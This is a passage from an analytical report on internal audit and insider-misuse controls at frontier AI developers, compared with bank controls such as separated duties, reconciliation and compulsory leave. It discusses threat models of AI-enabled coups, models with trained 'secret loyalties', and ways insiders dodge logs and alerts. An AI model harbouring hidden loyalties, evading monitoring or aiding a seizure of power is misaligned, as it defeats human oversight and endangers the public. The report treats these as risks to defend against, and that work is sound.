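The developer has to give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. That protects secrets, but an auditor who can't copy anything will struggle to analyse 10,000 access grants. A clean room with analysis software would solve most of this problem.

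The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given the senior staff responsible for compliance enough power.

That assessment could cover much of what the invented audit tested. As in California and New York, the framework has to cover transfers of unreleased weights by insiders. It also has to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, but it doesn't have to cover smaller misuse, such as a contractor browsing another team's folder. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but if Schuett is right that methods for auditing frontier AI don't exist yet, the first auditors will have a lot of freedom. One might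 plant violations, while another might just read the policies and interview the head of security.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no audit requirement equivalent to Illinois's. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

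A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report has to describe the auditor's methods, so readers may learn whether the auditor tested 25 approvals or 299, unless the developer redacts that part.

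## Misuse by executives and by those who run the controls

An audit can test whether staff follow the rules, but some people can change the rules, the logs or the tests. Management override means that a senior person sets aside a control that binds everyone else. For example, a chief executive who wants to use a helpful-only model in private could tell the head of security that a confidential deal requires access without logging. The head of security works for the chief executive and may well agree. The exception would look legitimate in the records because someone with authority approved it.

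System administrators can grant themselves access and delete the evidence. Security staff and auditors know what triggers an alert, so they can keep their own misuse just below the alert threshold.

In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp used his administrator's access at Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, to copy gigabytes of company data, and he cut the retention period of some logs to one day. He then joined the team responding to the theft, and while on that team he sent the company an anonymous ransom demand for about $2 million. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and received a six-year sentence.

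There seems to be no proven public case of an executive at a leading AI developer misusing an internal model. Public evidence about executives mostly concerns safety reviews. Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman wrongly told her a model could skip a safety review, and Devin Kim's lawsuit alleges that an xAI co-founder misrepresented a model to avoid tests. Both claims are unproven. xAI has never disclosed the seniority of the person responsible for Grok's May 2025 prompt change.

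### Logs that administrators can't change

Administrators should be able to add entries to a log but not edit or delete them. The simplest way to do this is to send each entry within seconds to storage that a separate team runs and that the administrators don't have the passwords to.

A chain of fingerprints reveals tampering with a log. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint, so editing entry 500 changes every fingerprint from there on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the software can send the newest fingerprint every hour to somebody outside the company, such as a law firm that works for the audit committee. A forger could then rewrite only the entries made since the last fingerprint was sent without being noticed.

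The chain of log entries shows that nobody changed an entry after the system wrote it, but an administrator could still keep the system from writing entries by switching logging off for an hour or routing an executive's requests around it. If each machine sent a signal every minute, the missing hour would appear as a gap. A machine that never joined the logging system would leave no gap, so auditors would need computing and billing records to find it. Having a separate team keep the logs also helps less if both teams answer to the same executive, who can give orders to each.

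### Approval that binds the chief executive

Two-person approval should apply to executives too, but the second person may find it hard to refuse their boss. Suppose twenty people can approve access to a helpful-only model, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing to an improper request from the chief executive. If the chief executive can ask them one after another, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the software picks one approver at random and a refusal is final, the chance is 5%.

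This assumes that the approvers decide independently, and 5% is probably too low when the requester sets the approver's pay. For executives' requests, the second approver should therefore be someone whose job and pay the board controls. This slows urgent requests, which executives will dislike.

An executive can also get around the approval rule by having a trusted engineer make a new model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further) and that any such run could remove a model's safeguards. The rule therefore has to cover fine-tuning runs as well as existing models. Requiring a second person to approve every experiment would be impractical, so the company would have to limit the rule to its most capable models and check runs on other models afterwards.

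### Sending every exception to the board

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every consequential decision about an AI system be recorded in writing before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Anyone who overrode a warning would be named in it. An outside supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

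A developer could apply this to exceptions to its access rules. The software would send each exception directly to the board's audit committee, because a quarterly summary written by management could leave out the awkward ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone objected. If executives asked for forty exceptions in a year and got all forty, the directors should ask whether anyone had seriously considered refusing.

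Executives can avoid having an exception recorded by changing the rule instead. When Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it announced the change as a revision of the standard. A list of exceptions wouldn't have included that change, so the board also needs a list of rule changes that shows the old and new wording side by side.

Directors also have to act on what they receive. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the name in the record "decoration" if the record can't change anything, and they regard a power to stop a system as only a claim until someone has used or tested that power.

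### A head of audit whom management can't dismiss

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the board should authorise the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive. Otherwise, an executive under investigation could fire the person in charge of the investigation.

Executives can also put pressure on auditors in subtler ways than dismissal. Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal audit, meaning that auditors come to serve the people they are supposed to check. An executive can cut the audit budget, delay handing over documents for weeks, or hint that the head of audit could become finance chief. To limit this pressure, the audit committee can set the audit budget and the head of audit's pay, and meet the head of audit without management present. It can also bar them from taking a management job for two years after they leave the post, though this may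 put off good candidates. It is harder to make rules that stop auditors from favoring executives out of friendship or a wish to seem helpful.

Auditors can misuse their access too. Another team should monitor what they open, and an outside specialist should plant violations without telling the auditors. The standards require an outside assessment of internal audit at least every five years, but almost everything the auditors test at an AI developer will have changed by then.

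Few developers promise even a basic internal audit arrangement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks, and seven got 0% for involving internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for committing to "independent internal audit". The scores cover only what companies have published, so some may do more in private.

### Boards and controlling founders

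A head of audit who reports to the board is only as independent as the board. The board also depends on executives for information, which helps an executive who wants to hide something. In the same comparison of frameworks, only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean technology company, scored above 25% for having a board risk committee responsible for AI safety.

Even a board with the legal power to remove an executive may be unable to make the removal last. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

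At some companies, a founder can also replace the directors. Suppose a founder owns 15% of the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder then has 64% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through shares of this kind. This isn't evidence of misuse, but a founder with that much control can remove directors who restrict the founder's access to a model.

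A company can let people with no financial stake in it elect directors, as Anthropic does through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. That makes it harder for an executive to remove critics from the board, but the trust's members still need a source of information other than management.

### Outside reviewers

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR may also publicly dispute a redaction, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

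Developers usually have some influence over what outside evaluators publish about them. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The four developers that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested.

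METR's access at Anthropic is broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. If an executive kept some model use hidden from those teams, METR probably wouldn't see it either.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. One of the groups, Apollo Research, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but the rule would still be a serious obstacle in a case of executive misuse, where an employee's account may be the only evidence at first.

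Staff must also be able to speak to reviewers in private. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published in The Indian Express, one measure under discussion in October was to have developers' employees observe the reviewers at work. That would help protect trade secrets, but few employees would accuse their chief executive in front of a colleague.

Financial ties can also make reviewers cautious. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but losing it would still reduce Accenture's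 revenue.

A clear advantage of outside tests is that insiders needn't know what is in them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Outside reviewers could similarly choose which executive exceptions to examine without telling anyone at the company in advance.

### A few leaders with sole access

Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model. They might gradually begin using it for personal ends or plan to from the start, and in the worst case they use it to overthrow an elected government. A Forethought report sets out the argument in more detail. Both reports are about future systems, and the argument depends on several assumptions.

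AI has to surpass the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this would take far more capable models than existed then, and that people disagreed widely about when such models would arrive. The objection that models are not capable enough has since become weaker. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that no human directed the individual steps when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Defeating a country's defences would be much harder than that break-in.

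This risk also depends on only a few people controlling the best models. Forethought expects companies to restrict dangerous models while chief executives demand unmonitored access, perhaps on grounds of productivity or legal liability. Fewer human researchers will also need access once AI can do the research. One objection to the idea that control will be this concentrated is that developers make money by selling their models and rivals have similar ones. Even Claude Mythos Preview went to 40 outside companies.

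Forethought replies that a short lead could become a large one if AI speeds up research. In an example from Stix and colleagues, algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year instead of the usual three. At that rate, they become three times as efficient in six months, which would normally take a year. The objection is still fairly strong while several developers are close together, but it would fail if one pulled far ahead.

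Misuse of this kind succeeds only if nobody notices in time to stop it. Stix and colleagues argue that better software could produce a sudden jump in capability without the chip purchases that outsiders watch for. But the work would still occupy existing chips, and other staff would wonder where the capacity had gone. Forethought responds that senior people influence who gets computing power, and that AI may have replaced those staff. This seems plausible at a company that has automated most of its research, but much less so at one where thousands of researchers compete for chips.

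Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help, so AI would also have to replace them. Forethought worries about AI systems that openly obey one person, or that have a "secret loyalty", a hidden aim of serving someone. Developers can train models to refuse illegal orders, and Forethought accepted in 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult at that time. However, it expects this to get easier as AI takes over AI development, and a helpful-only model already refuses few requests. A model might also betray the person relying on it, but that possibility is not reassuring.

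Finally, someone would have to use AI capability to take control of a state. Most of Forethought's military scenarios require armed forces to have widely deployed autonomous weapons that someone could command or hack. In another scenario, a company secretly builds its own weapons. Forethought also describes leaders using AI for persuasion and political strategy, which would not require autonomous weapons. Governments and rival developers would have their own AI, and even an excellent model would not give a chief executive an army. This looks like the weakest step for now, though that depends on what governments buy.

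### What internal audit could do about it

Internal auditors can check that executives' accounts are subject to the same register, logs and expiry dates as everyone else's. With the board's consent, they could also have someone with executive rights ask an administrator for unlogged access, and see whether the administrator refuses.

Computing power is the other good place to look. Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips and auditors can match 97% of the chip-hours to registered projects. The other 3% equals 6,000 chips running continuously, which is enough for a substantial secret project. Most of it will be idle time and labeling errors, but the auditors should keep asking until they can explain it.

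Internal auditors mostly can't detect secret loyalties trained into a model. Forethought recommends storing a model's fingerprint in several places right after training, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty trained in earlier. Finding one would take specialists with access to the training data, the code and the model's internals, and the methods still need research. Auditors also shouldn't rely only on the company's own AI to read the logs, because it might share the loyalty. A rival's model would be safer, but the company would have to let it read some of its most sensitive records.

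Auditors can't stop a project. They report to the board, and if a founder controls the board, the report may go no further. Stix and colleagues recommend a dedicated technical team to monitor internal use, a separate board to oversee it, and sharing critical information with government agencies. If the chief executive appoints both the team and the board, only sharing with government agencies gets the information to someone the chief executive doesn't control.

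Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but expects many would-be abusers to act only if an easy opportunity arises. Internal audit can reduce these opportunities by finding unmonitored executive access while executives still use it only for convenience, and asking the board to end it.

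## How the controls compare with those of large banks

A bank's supervisor can demand an explanation if directors don't act on internal audit findings, while an AI developer's directors can mostly decide for themselves whether to act. Banks also have decades of experience with staff who have valid logins, know the controls, and can cause huge losses from their desks. Regulators have turned much of that experience into written rules that AI developers can borrow from.

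### Which rules apply in 2026

The main international texts come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets standards for national regulators to adopt. The committee issued its guidance on internal auditors in *The internal audit function in banks* (2012). In February 2026, it published a consolidated draft of all its guidance (Basel Committee, 2026) and asked for comments by 26 June. The relevant chapter, *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), sets out twenty principles that largely repeat the 2012 text. The principles are guidance rather than law, and the committee wrote them mainly for large international banks.

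A shorter, more general standard requires supervisors to make sure banks have adequate internal controls. Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024) reproduces the version that took effect in April 2024.

US and UK regulators have been reconsidering some of their rules for banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, introduced "heightened standards" for risk management in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025, it proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, so that only the largest banks would be covered. The UK government and regulators began consulting in July 2025 on a lighter version of their rules on senior managers. These proposals mostly concern which banks and managers the rules cover and how much paperwork they create, so the controls are still a fair basis for comparison.

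| Control | Bank rule or guidance | Purpose | Nearest practice at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating those who trade from those who confirm and record | Basel's Principle 26 | Nobody can both make a deal and vouch for it | Second approval for access to weights; review of code and prompts |
| Daily reconciliation | US and European derivatives rules for large dealers | Finds invented or wrongly recorded trades | Comparing running models with an approval register, though public evidence of this is thin |
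| Position limits | US Volcker Rule | Limits what one desk can lose before someone else steps in | Anthropic's limits on data leaving the machines that store weights |
| Compulsory leave | Federal Reserve guidance, 1996 | Exposes schemes that need daily attention | No known public example |
| Surveillance of trades and messages | Market-abuse and record-keeping rules | Finds suspicious trades and preserves evidence | Logging prompts and having AI review them |
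| Access reviews | New York's cybersecurity rule | Removes access that nobody needs | Temporary access to weights in Anthropic's 2024 plans |
| Internal audit with board access | Basel Committee; OCC standards | Directors hear from someone management can't silence | Corporate audit functions at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft |
| Supervisors who examine the auditors | Basel Committee | Shows whether the auditors are any good | Outside audits in Illinois from 2028; METR staff inside Anthropic |
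| Personal liability of managers | UK senior managers regime | Gives a named person a reason to check | None specific to AI safety; executives of listed US companies certify the accounts |

### Separate duties and daily reconciliation

Principle 26 calls for banks to separate the people who commit the bank's money from those who pay it out and those who keep the accounts. Suppose a trader hides a loss by recording a profitable $50 million bond deal that never happened. Operations staff, who aren't allowed to trade, ask the company named in the record to confirm it, and that company replies that it has never heard of the deal. To keep the loss hidden, the trader needs an accomplice in operations or at the other company.

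Large dealers also compare their full lists of contracts with each other. US and European derivatives rules generally require this every business day for two dealers with 500 or more open contracts between them. Inside each bank, finance staff value the positions daily, using prices the traders didn't supply, and compare the result with the profit the traders reported.

An AI developer can copy banks' separation of duties fairly easily. The engineers who run a model shouldn't approve it, keep the register or be able to edit the logs. Often only the people who built a deployment understand it, but someone else can confirm it without judging the science. They only need to check that the model's fingerprint, users and safeguards match the approval.

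The other company in the bond example is useful because it keeps its own records for its own reasons. An AI developer's closest equivalent is a cloud provider, which counts chip-hours to bill for them. A developer that owns its chips gets no bill, so it has to rely on records such as electricity use and network traffic, which should be kept by people who don't run models.

### Limits on what one person can risk

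A position limit is the most that a trader or desk may have at stake at one time. The Volcker Rule restricts US banks' trading for their own profit but lets them make markets for customers if they meet conditions that include limits on each desk's positions. Risk staff monitor the positions, and traders can't raise their own limits. If a desk exceeds its limit, its traders have to explain why or cut the position.

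Anthropic's limit on outgoing data is similar to the limits banks place on traders, and a developer could also limit computing power. For example, a researcher might be free to start jobs on up to 64 chips but need someone else's approval for a job on 2,000. The limit has to apply to the researcher's running total, because otherwise they could start 32 jobs of 64 chips each. Banks add up a trader's positions for the same reason. Such a limit would not affect most small experiments but would stop someone from retraining a very large model in private.

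Limits are much less useful for controlling what people ask a model. The possible loss on a trading position usually grows with its size, so halving the limit roughly halves the possible loss. Harm from a model grows less predictably with the number of requests. A cap of 200 requests a day on a helpful-only model would slow down an employee running a hacking campaign, but it wouldn't stop one who needs a single good answer about a pathogen.

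### Two weeks away from the desk

In 1996, the Federal Reserve recommended that banks make staff in sensitive positions take at least two consecutive weeks off each year. While they are away, they can't log in from home, and someone else does their job.

This works because many frauds need constant attention. A trader who has booked fake deals has to answer questions about them and replace each one before payment falls due. When the trader is away, the questions go to a stand-in who doesn't know the cover story.

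There seems to be no public example of an AI developer requiring leave for this purpose. Mandatory leave could help expose unapproved deployments, because someone has to restart a model on an internal server when it crashes and handle its users' complaints. It would probably have done little to expose Linwei Ding, since files in a personal account need no upkeep.

AI agents make compulsory leave less effective, because an agent can keep a scheme going while its owner is away. The company would have to suspend the absent employee's agents or hand them, with their instructions, to the stand-in. If the stand-in can't work out what an agent is for, security staff should find out.

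Compulsory leave makes most sense for the people who administer the weight store, the logs and the approval system. If sixty administrators each take two weeks a year, two or three will be away at any time on average. The company needs stand-ins anyway, since people fall ill and resign. Requiring leave of every researcher would cost far more and catch less. For administrators, it looks like one of the cheapest bank controls that AI developers could copy.

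### Trades, messages and permissions

UK and EU market-abuse rules require firms that handle trades to look for suspicious ones and report them to the regulator. The firms also have to record phone calls and messages about trades and generally keep them for five years. US brokers have to keep business messages for at least three years. Since 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms more than $3 billion in total because staff did business over WhatsApp, personal texts and other channels that the firms weren't recording.

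Bankers have good reason to know that they can't use disappearing messages for business. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers, it said that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but the researchers also disputed what they had been allowed to discuss. A bank-style rule would have settled the question of the channel and left a record of the messages, but it wouldn't have settled what the researchers could discuss.

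Trade surveillance can use later price movements as evidence, but prompt monitoring has no comparable signal. If a trader buys a company's shares the day before a takeover offer, the jump in price makes the trade look suspicious and shows how much it earned. A reviewer who sees a strange prompt has to judge it from the context, and may never find out whether the judgement was right.

Access reviews need less adapting, and a developer could adopt New York's access requirements for financial companies almost word for word. The state's cybersecurity rule requires these companies to limit access to what each person's job needs, review all access at least once a year, and promptly remove it when someone leaves. The Department of Financial Services, which enforces the rule, also includes the office that will receive AI developers' incident reports.

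An AI developer would have to review staff access more than once a year, because a yearly review could easily have missed the six weeks in which Claude Mythos Preview was secret. It would be better to review access whenever a more dangerous model goes into internal use, and every month or so after that.

### What a bank's internal auditors may see and do

The Basel Committee expects a bank's board to approve a written charter that gives internal auditors "full and unconditional access" to records, data and property, including the minutes of every decision-making body. Auditors may speak to any member of staff and start work on their own initiative under a plan the board has approved. Their scope covers all of the bank's activities, including outsourced work. At an AI developer, the same scope would include the vendor platforms where contractors rate a model's answers.

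This seems to conflict with Gomez and colleagues' advice to show most auditors only policies and similar documents. But a charter could give the audit function the right to see everything while letting only a few specialists use that right for the most sensitive material. Management shouldn't be able to choose the specialists or refuse them access.

The Basel chapter also lists things for auditors to examine, including the bank's main reconciliations, its controls against irregular trading, and how well its compliance function does its job. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to examine how staff explain mismatches between running models and the register, what happens to transfer alerts, and whether compliance staff ever refuse a request.

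One requirement is that the head of internal audit tell the board when senior management and the risk function hold very different views of how much risk the bank is taking, if the risk function hasn't already done so. Suppose an AI developer's head of safety thinks a helpful-only model is too dangerous for 300 staff to use, and the chief executive overrules them. Under a similar rule, the auditors would have to make sure the directors heard about the disagreement, even if the head of safety had decided not to tell them.

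Basel also gives detailed guidance on independence. People who set auditors' pay shouldn't work in the teams the auditors examine. Auditors should change assignments periodically, and anyone who joins from another department should wait before auditing that department. Basel advises large banks to do most audits with their own staff and bring in outside experts for particular jobs, which supports the mixed arrangement that Gomez and colleagues prefer.

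Those experts shouldn't audit a part of the bank they recently advised, or sell consulting to a function they have just audited. Accenture is both Anthropic's evaluator and its business partner, which would be awkward by that standard, although it isn't part of Anthropic's internal audit.

US regulators have gone further on the head of audit's status. Under the OCC's heightened standards, the head of audit ranks one level below the chief executive, and the board's audit committee approves their appointment, removal and pay. In 2013, the Federal Reserve told banks with more than $10 billion in assets that if the head of audit reports day to day to someone other than the chief executive, the audit committee should write down why. An AI developer could adopt both practices voluntarily.

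### Supervisors who examine the auditors

Supervisors and outside auditors are even more independent than internal audit, as Schuett points out in his account of the three lines. The Basel Committee wants bank supervisors to meet internal auditors regularly, sometimes without senior management present. Supervisors can ask for the auditors' reports and should judge whether the auditors have enough authority inside the bank. If the auditors lack it, the board has to write a plan to fix this, and the supervisor tracks its progress.

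The bank must also promptly tell its supervisor when a head of internal audit takes up or leaves the post, and explain the circumstances of a departure. The supervisor should consider meeting the departing head to ask why they left. An executive can still force out an awkward auditor, but has to expect the auditor to tell the supervisor.

No authority is publicly known to have this kind of relationship with an AI developer's internal auditors. The outside auditors that Illinois requires from 2028 will assess internal controls, but only once a year, and the developer chooses and pays them. METR's staff work inside Anthropic and can publish criticism, but they can't order Anthropic to fix anything. New York's new AI office might suit this role, because its department already examines banks and employs people who know how to question an audit team. The office would need time to build the technical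 knowledge.

The Basel chapter warns banks' audit committees against assuming that internal audit works well just because the supervisor hasn't found a weakness. The warning also applies to an AI developer's directors, who may soon receive several outside reports on different parts of the company and mistake them for a full check of its controls.

### Managers who answer personally

Since March 2016, each senior manager at a UK bank, including the head of internal audit, has had a written statement of their responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager if they can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised an IT supplier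 properly.

A manager who could be fined has a reason to ask for evidence before anything goes wrong. For almost a year, nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed that the biological-weapons filters were off on its feedback platforms. If one executive's written responsibilities had included those platforms, that executive might well have had the filters tested, if only for self-protection.

The state AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set penalties for companies of at most $1 million for a first violation. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The embarrassment would probably matter more to the company than the fine, but even a modest personal fine or a ban could matter a great deal to an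 executive.

Personal liability also gives managers a motive to hide problems or to refuse responsibility for difficult areas. The UK test of reasonable steps partly addresses this, because a manager who looked for a fault and reported it has a defence. An AI developer can do something similar without a new law. Its board could assign every major control to a named executive and cut the bonus of anyone who ignored a finding, without penalising those who reported problems in their own area.

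### Which AI developers have an audit function

Internal audit is standard at listed companies, banks and public bodies, according to Gomez and colleagues. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft all have internal audit functions that their boards' audit committees oversee. xAI now also belongs to a listed company, because its owner, SpaceX, went public in June 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes.

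A corporate audit team can spend years on accounts, payroll and data centres without checking who has access to an unreleased model. Microsoft's public commitment to independent internal audit for its AI safety framework is more useful evidence than the existence of an audit department, because it specifically concerns the company's AI models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have committees and posts that cover part of the work. OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024, and the company hired Scott Schools as chief compliance officer that October. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Directors like these can ask good questions, but someone independent still has to test the answers.

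Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance with its main safety policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in 2024. A bank would normally give those jobs to different people, because the person who leads the research has an interest in concluding that it followed the rules.

Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page lists certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To meet the standard, companies must carry out internal audits at planned intervals, using impartial auditors. Anthropic should therefore have some form of internal audit, but the standard doesn't require a permanent audit function that reports to the board, so Anthropic could be certified without one.

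Anthropic has also listed on the stock market since Schuett observed that leading developers didn't seem to have an internal audit function, and the listing has given the company new reasons to set one up.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. US rules require a listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors and a confidential way for staff to send that committee complaints about accounting. The committee also hires and oversees the outside accounting firm.

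Anthropic is exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules on boards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. The Standard explains that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, so an executive can help choose candidates for the board. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee.

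Not all stock exchanges require listed companies to have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange does, and it gives newly listed companies a year to set one up. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are all listed on Nasdaq.

Under financial-reporting law, the chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Management must also assess the controls behind the accounts, usually from the second annual report onward. At large companies, an outside firm also gives an opinion on those controls. Some newly listed companies can put off that opinion for up to five years as "emerging growth" companies, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the box for that status unticked. Under the long-standing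 timetable, the first outside opinion on Anthropic's financial controls would come in early 2028.

These rules mainly protect investors from false accounts. Accountants look for errors large enough to matter to an investor, and for a loss-making company they often set that level at around 0.5% to 1% of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, so errors below about $170 million might not count. A secret $50 million training run would be well under that level, and an employee copying the weights might not affect the accounts at all.

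Financial controls can still help detect misuse of computing power. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to $69.8 billion of purchases and leases over twelve months, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Finance staff have their own reasons to ask what the company got for that money. If they and the security team used the same records of chip-hours, anyone running an unexplained project would have to get it past both teams.

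A stock market listing could also force a company to disclose a theft that state AI laws would let it keep quiet. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The theft of a leading model's weights, including by an insider, could easily qualify. But the company itself decides whether an incident is material, and the only test is importance to investors. It might not have to report a contractor's misuse of a helpful-only model that endangered the public but didn't affect the share price.

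Share-offering papers, too, are more useful for warning investors than for showing whether controls work. Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The draft that Hindustan Times describes gave no figure for spending on safety, although Anthropic said separately that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research computing in one sample week in July. A detailed warning that staff might steal a model protects the company against a shareholder lawsuit, but shareholders don't learn from it how many planted violations the security team caught.

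Going public also gives staff a new way to misuse what they know. A researcher who sees an unreleased model's test results could buy or sell shares before the public finds out. To prevent this, banks keep lists of who knows about a deal and require approval for personal trades. A publicly traded developer needs similar lists for major model releases, and can start with the model's access log.

Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, until about mid-May 2027. Some employees may stay until they can sell, then leave. Security staff should plan for more resignations than usual that month, since each one requires a check of recent transfers.

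### Where the comparison fails

Bank controls rely heavily on the fact that money can't be in two places at once. If a trader hides a $10 million loss, the bank owes somebody money that doesn't appear on its books, and reconciling the accounts can expose the mismatch. Copying a model's weight file creates no such mismatch, because the original file is still there.

Computing power is more like money, because a chip running one person's secret project can't run anyone else's work at the same time. Reconciliation should therefore work much better for unapproved training runs and deployments than for stolen weights or design documents.

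Banks can absorb many of their losses. They can close a bad position, sometimes recover a payment, and hold capital against operational losses, including those from fraud by staff. A developer can't do much to recover model weights that someone has already passed on, and holding more capital wouldn't protect the people a stolen model might harm. This is a reason for developers to spend more than banks do on preventing the worst acts, including on controls that a bank would find too expensive and accept some losses instead.

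Finally, banks know much more than AI developers about how often things go wrong. Under the Basel standard for operational risk, larger banks collect ten years of data on their losses, in principle including every loss of €20,000 or more, with internal fraud as a separate category. Many also share anonymised data through ORX, an association that banks set up in 2002. A bank that has never had a rogue trader can therefore estimate how often other banks have had one and how much they lost.

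AI developers have almost nothing like this. If ten developers had each gone five years without a theft of weights, the theft rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as almost 6% a year at each company, or more than one theft every two years among the ten. It could be higher still if some thefts had gone unnoticed. A shared, anonymised record of incidents and near misses would give developers better estimates, especially if it included the planted violations that security staff failed to catch.

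## Failures that recur in banks and AI developers

AI developers have no shared record of insider incidents, so the best evidence on how their controls fail comes from individual cases. Bank cases help because regulators and banks have published investigations that give dates, amounts, and sometimes the reason staff closed each alert. Nothing that detailed seems to exist for an insider case at an AI developer.

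### Société Générale's 74 alerts

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, was supposed to earn small margins while keeping the bank's exposure to the market low. Instead, he secretly bet tens of billions of euros on the direction of European share indexes. He hid each bet by entering invented trades in the opposite direction, so that the two appeared to cancel out. He deleted the invented trades before anyone asked the supposed other side to confirm them, then entered new ones. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's inspectors, counts 947 invented trades.

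By the end of 2007 he had a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet €49 billion on rising indexes. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and lost €6.4 billion closing it over the next three days. The 2007 profit reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

The inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* reports 93 alerts, but the alerts listed in the bank's report add up to 74.

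Control staff nearly always followed their procedures, which told them to resolve a mismatch but not to check whether the trader's explanation was true. When they asked Kerviel about a mismatch, he gave an explanation or deleted the trade, and either response resolved it. He forged emails seven times to support his explanations. He also varied his invented trades so that he rarely dealt with the same control staff.

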